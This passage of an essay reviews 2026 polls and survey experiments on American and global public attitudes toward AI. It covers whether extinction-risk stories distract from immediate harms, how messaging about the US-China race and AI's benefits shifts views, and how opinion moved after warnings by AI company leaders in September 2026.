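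Campaigners have published similar results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for a coalition of actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. These polls add little by themselves, because a sponsor can choose a question that suits its cause, but they agree with the Fox News result.

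All of these questions describe a lost lead, not the permanent Chinese dominance that Aschenbrenner fears. Voters might choose differently if they believed caution would lead to that dominance.

Many voters are also wrong about who is ahead in the AI race. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were equal, and 33% were unsure. American models were some months ahead. Warnings about Chinese progress may have contributed to this mistake, though Pew did not ask where people got the idea. The mistake has not led voters to demand faster development, although the models of racing might lead one to expect that it would.

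### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

To measure how a single story affects attitudes, researchers give different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Polls cannot isolate that effect because they record what people think after years of hearing all three stories.

If stories of doom are a distraction, as critics charge, people who read about extinction should care less about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

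One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating.

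| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

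Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, the usual standard, which allows one false positive in 20 tests, would still produce about three or four apparent effects. They therefore also applied a stricter standard, which is the one "not significant" refers to here.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In June, participants made the same judgement on a ten-point scale, and the rise of 0.31 did not pass the stricter statistical test. Worry about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

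Only the result in the last row supports the distraction charge. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The June experiment, which had more participants and had each of them rate every statement, did not reproduce this. Its figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as May's looks unlikely.

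In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. This helps put Quinnipiac's 73% in perspective. Many people say they are concerned about human survival when a pollster raises it, but they think other harms are more likely.

### Messages about the race and the benefits

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier experiment, which the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in 2018. One group of Americans read a nationalist message about AI, another read about the risks of an arms race with China, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. All four groups then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

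Most of the messages changed attitudes little, but people who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed 27% less with investing more in military AI. They were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives, while the other groups agreed about equally with both. The nationalist message did not noticeably increase support for investment. That may be because Americans had already heard plenty of talk about beating China, whereas the argument that racing is itself dangerous was new to many of them.

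Eight years later, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international AI rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans still had no clear preference. People who saw AI as riskier were also more supportive of rules that put safety before innovation. This is a correlation, so it does not show that frightening people would change the rules they want.

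There is better evidence that a story about benefits can change policy views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI and the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about AI's environmental effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. But the experiment covered only the environment, and other promises, such as a cure for cancer, might have a larger or smaller effect.

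Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared talk of extinction with talk of nearer harms. They argue that extinction fails to mobilise people because they avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. In their tests, messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction did. Most of the team work for campaigning organisations, which gives them a reason to look for effective messages but also a stake in the result. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract people from nearer harms, because it holds their attention less well than those harms do.

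### What one text cannot show

People in a control group that reads nothing have still lived through years of news about AI, so these experiments measure the effect of one more text rather than of everything participants had already heard. Someone who has heard about killer machines since childhood may barely react to five more headlines, even if such stories shaped their views long ago.

Hoes and Gilardi asked people for ratings in the same survey in which they read the headlines, so we can't tell from the results whether the effect on worry about extinction fades within days or builds up as people hear the claim again. A better test would send some people regular articles for several months and question them again long after the last one.

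The experiments also don't test whether the speaker matters. Participants read text that looked like a newspaper article, not a statement from an executive with a financial interest in AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the same message might have less effect if it came from Altman.

Hoes and Gilardi give good reason to doubt that talk of extinction distracts the public from other dangers, but their results cannot show whether it distracts editors and officials. The case for distraction is strongest for editors and officials, because a person can rate every danger as serious, while a newspaper has only one front page and a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. In 2023 the White House's safety commitments covered only future models, though most people's main worries were probably about existing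 harms.

### Did opinion move after September 2026?

The warnings of September 2026 were a different kind of test, with weeks of coverage instead of five headlines. If they had changed many minds, more people should have wanted AI to slow down afterwards. Fox News, Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) had all asked people about the pace of AI earlier in the year.

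| 2026 | Pollster | AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News, registered voters | About 60% |
| February | Pew, with a "not sure" option | 63% |
| Early May | YouGov, volunteer panel | 71% |
| Late September | AP-NORC | 64% |

There is no sign of a jump. Because the pollsters used different questions and samples, this comparison could miss a change of a few points, but not a dramatic one. Quinnipiac did repeat a question. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. This is an imperfect test, because someone could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm from AI at work or at home.

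Fear of extinction from AI was also common long before September 2026, so most of the public already partly believed what the companies' leaders were telling them by then. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it the next year.

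The gap between the parties may have changed more than overall opinion. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) had described AI as an issue that had not strongly polarised voters in advanced democracies. Trump rejected a slowdown and called the fear of extinction a hoax ten days before AP-NORC began its interviews, and some Republicans may have followed him. This is only a possibility because the polls came from different pollsters, but if it is right, Trump's reply moved opinion more than the companies' warnings did.

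Public opinion turned against AI in 2026, but the shift began before September. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey conducted in May, nearly 40% of respondents thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share was almost half.

Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October and also found that attitudes had become more negative. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people thought AI was moving too fast, and that young adults were driving a rise in worry about the environment and education. Neither subject is central to the companies' warnings, so the worry more likely comes from data centres and AI in classrooms, which people can see for themselves.

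### Has the optimism persuaded anyone?

The best evidence that the boom story improved American attitudes to AI is that they became more positive for two years before cooling in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). But millions of people also tried AI for the first time in those years, and some may have liked it regardless of what Altman wrote. In March, YouGov (2026) found that people who had not used AI were especially pessimistic. Among those who had only seen others use it, 62% expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. Using AI may win people over, or optimists may be more willing to try it.

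Americans accept part of the story. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that they are optimistic about AI's contribution to science but worried about jobs. They also want AI development to slow down, not stop. This combination is close to what Amodei asked for in September, though probably few of them got these views from him.

Over a longer period, the companies' optimism has not won over the public. When Pew first asked in 2021, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. The first version of Pew's question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech as an example, which may have made AI sound tamer, but the change in wording is unlikely to explain so large a shift.

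People in much of the world are more hopeful about AI than Americans are. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In the United States, 35% described AI's present effect on society as negative and 10% as positive, with most of the rest calling it mixed (Ipsos, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*). OpenAI and Google make much the same promises everywhere, so the differences probably depend more on people's jobs, governments and past experience of new technology than on what the companies tell them.
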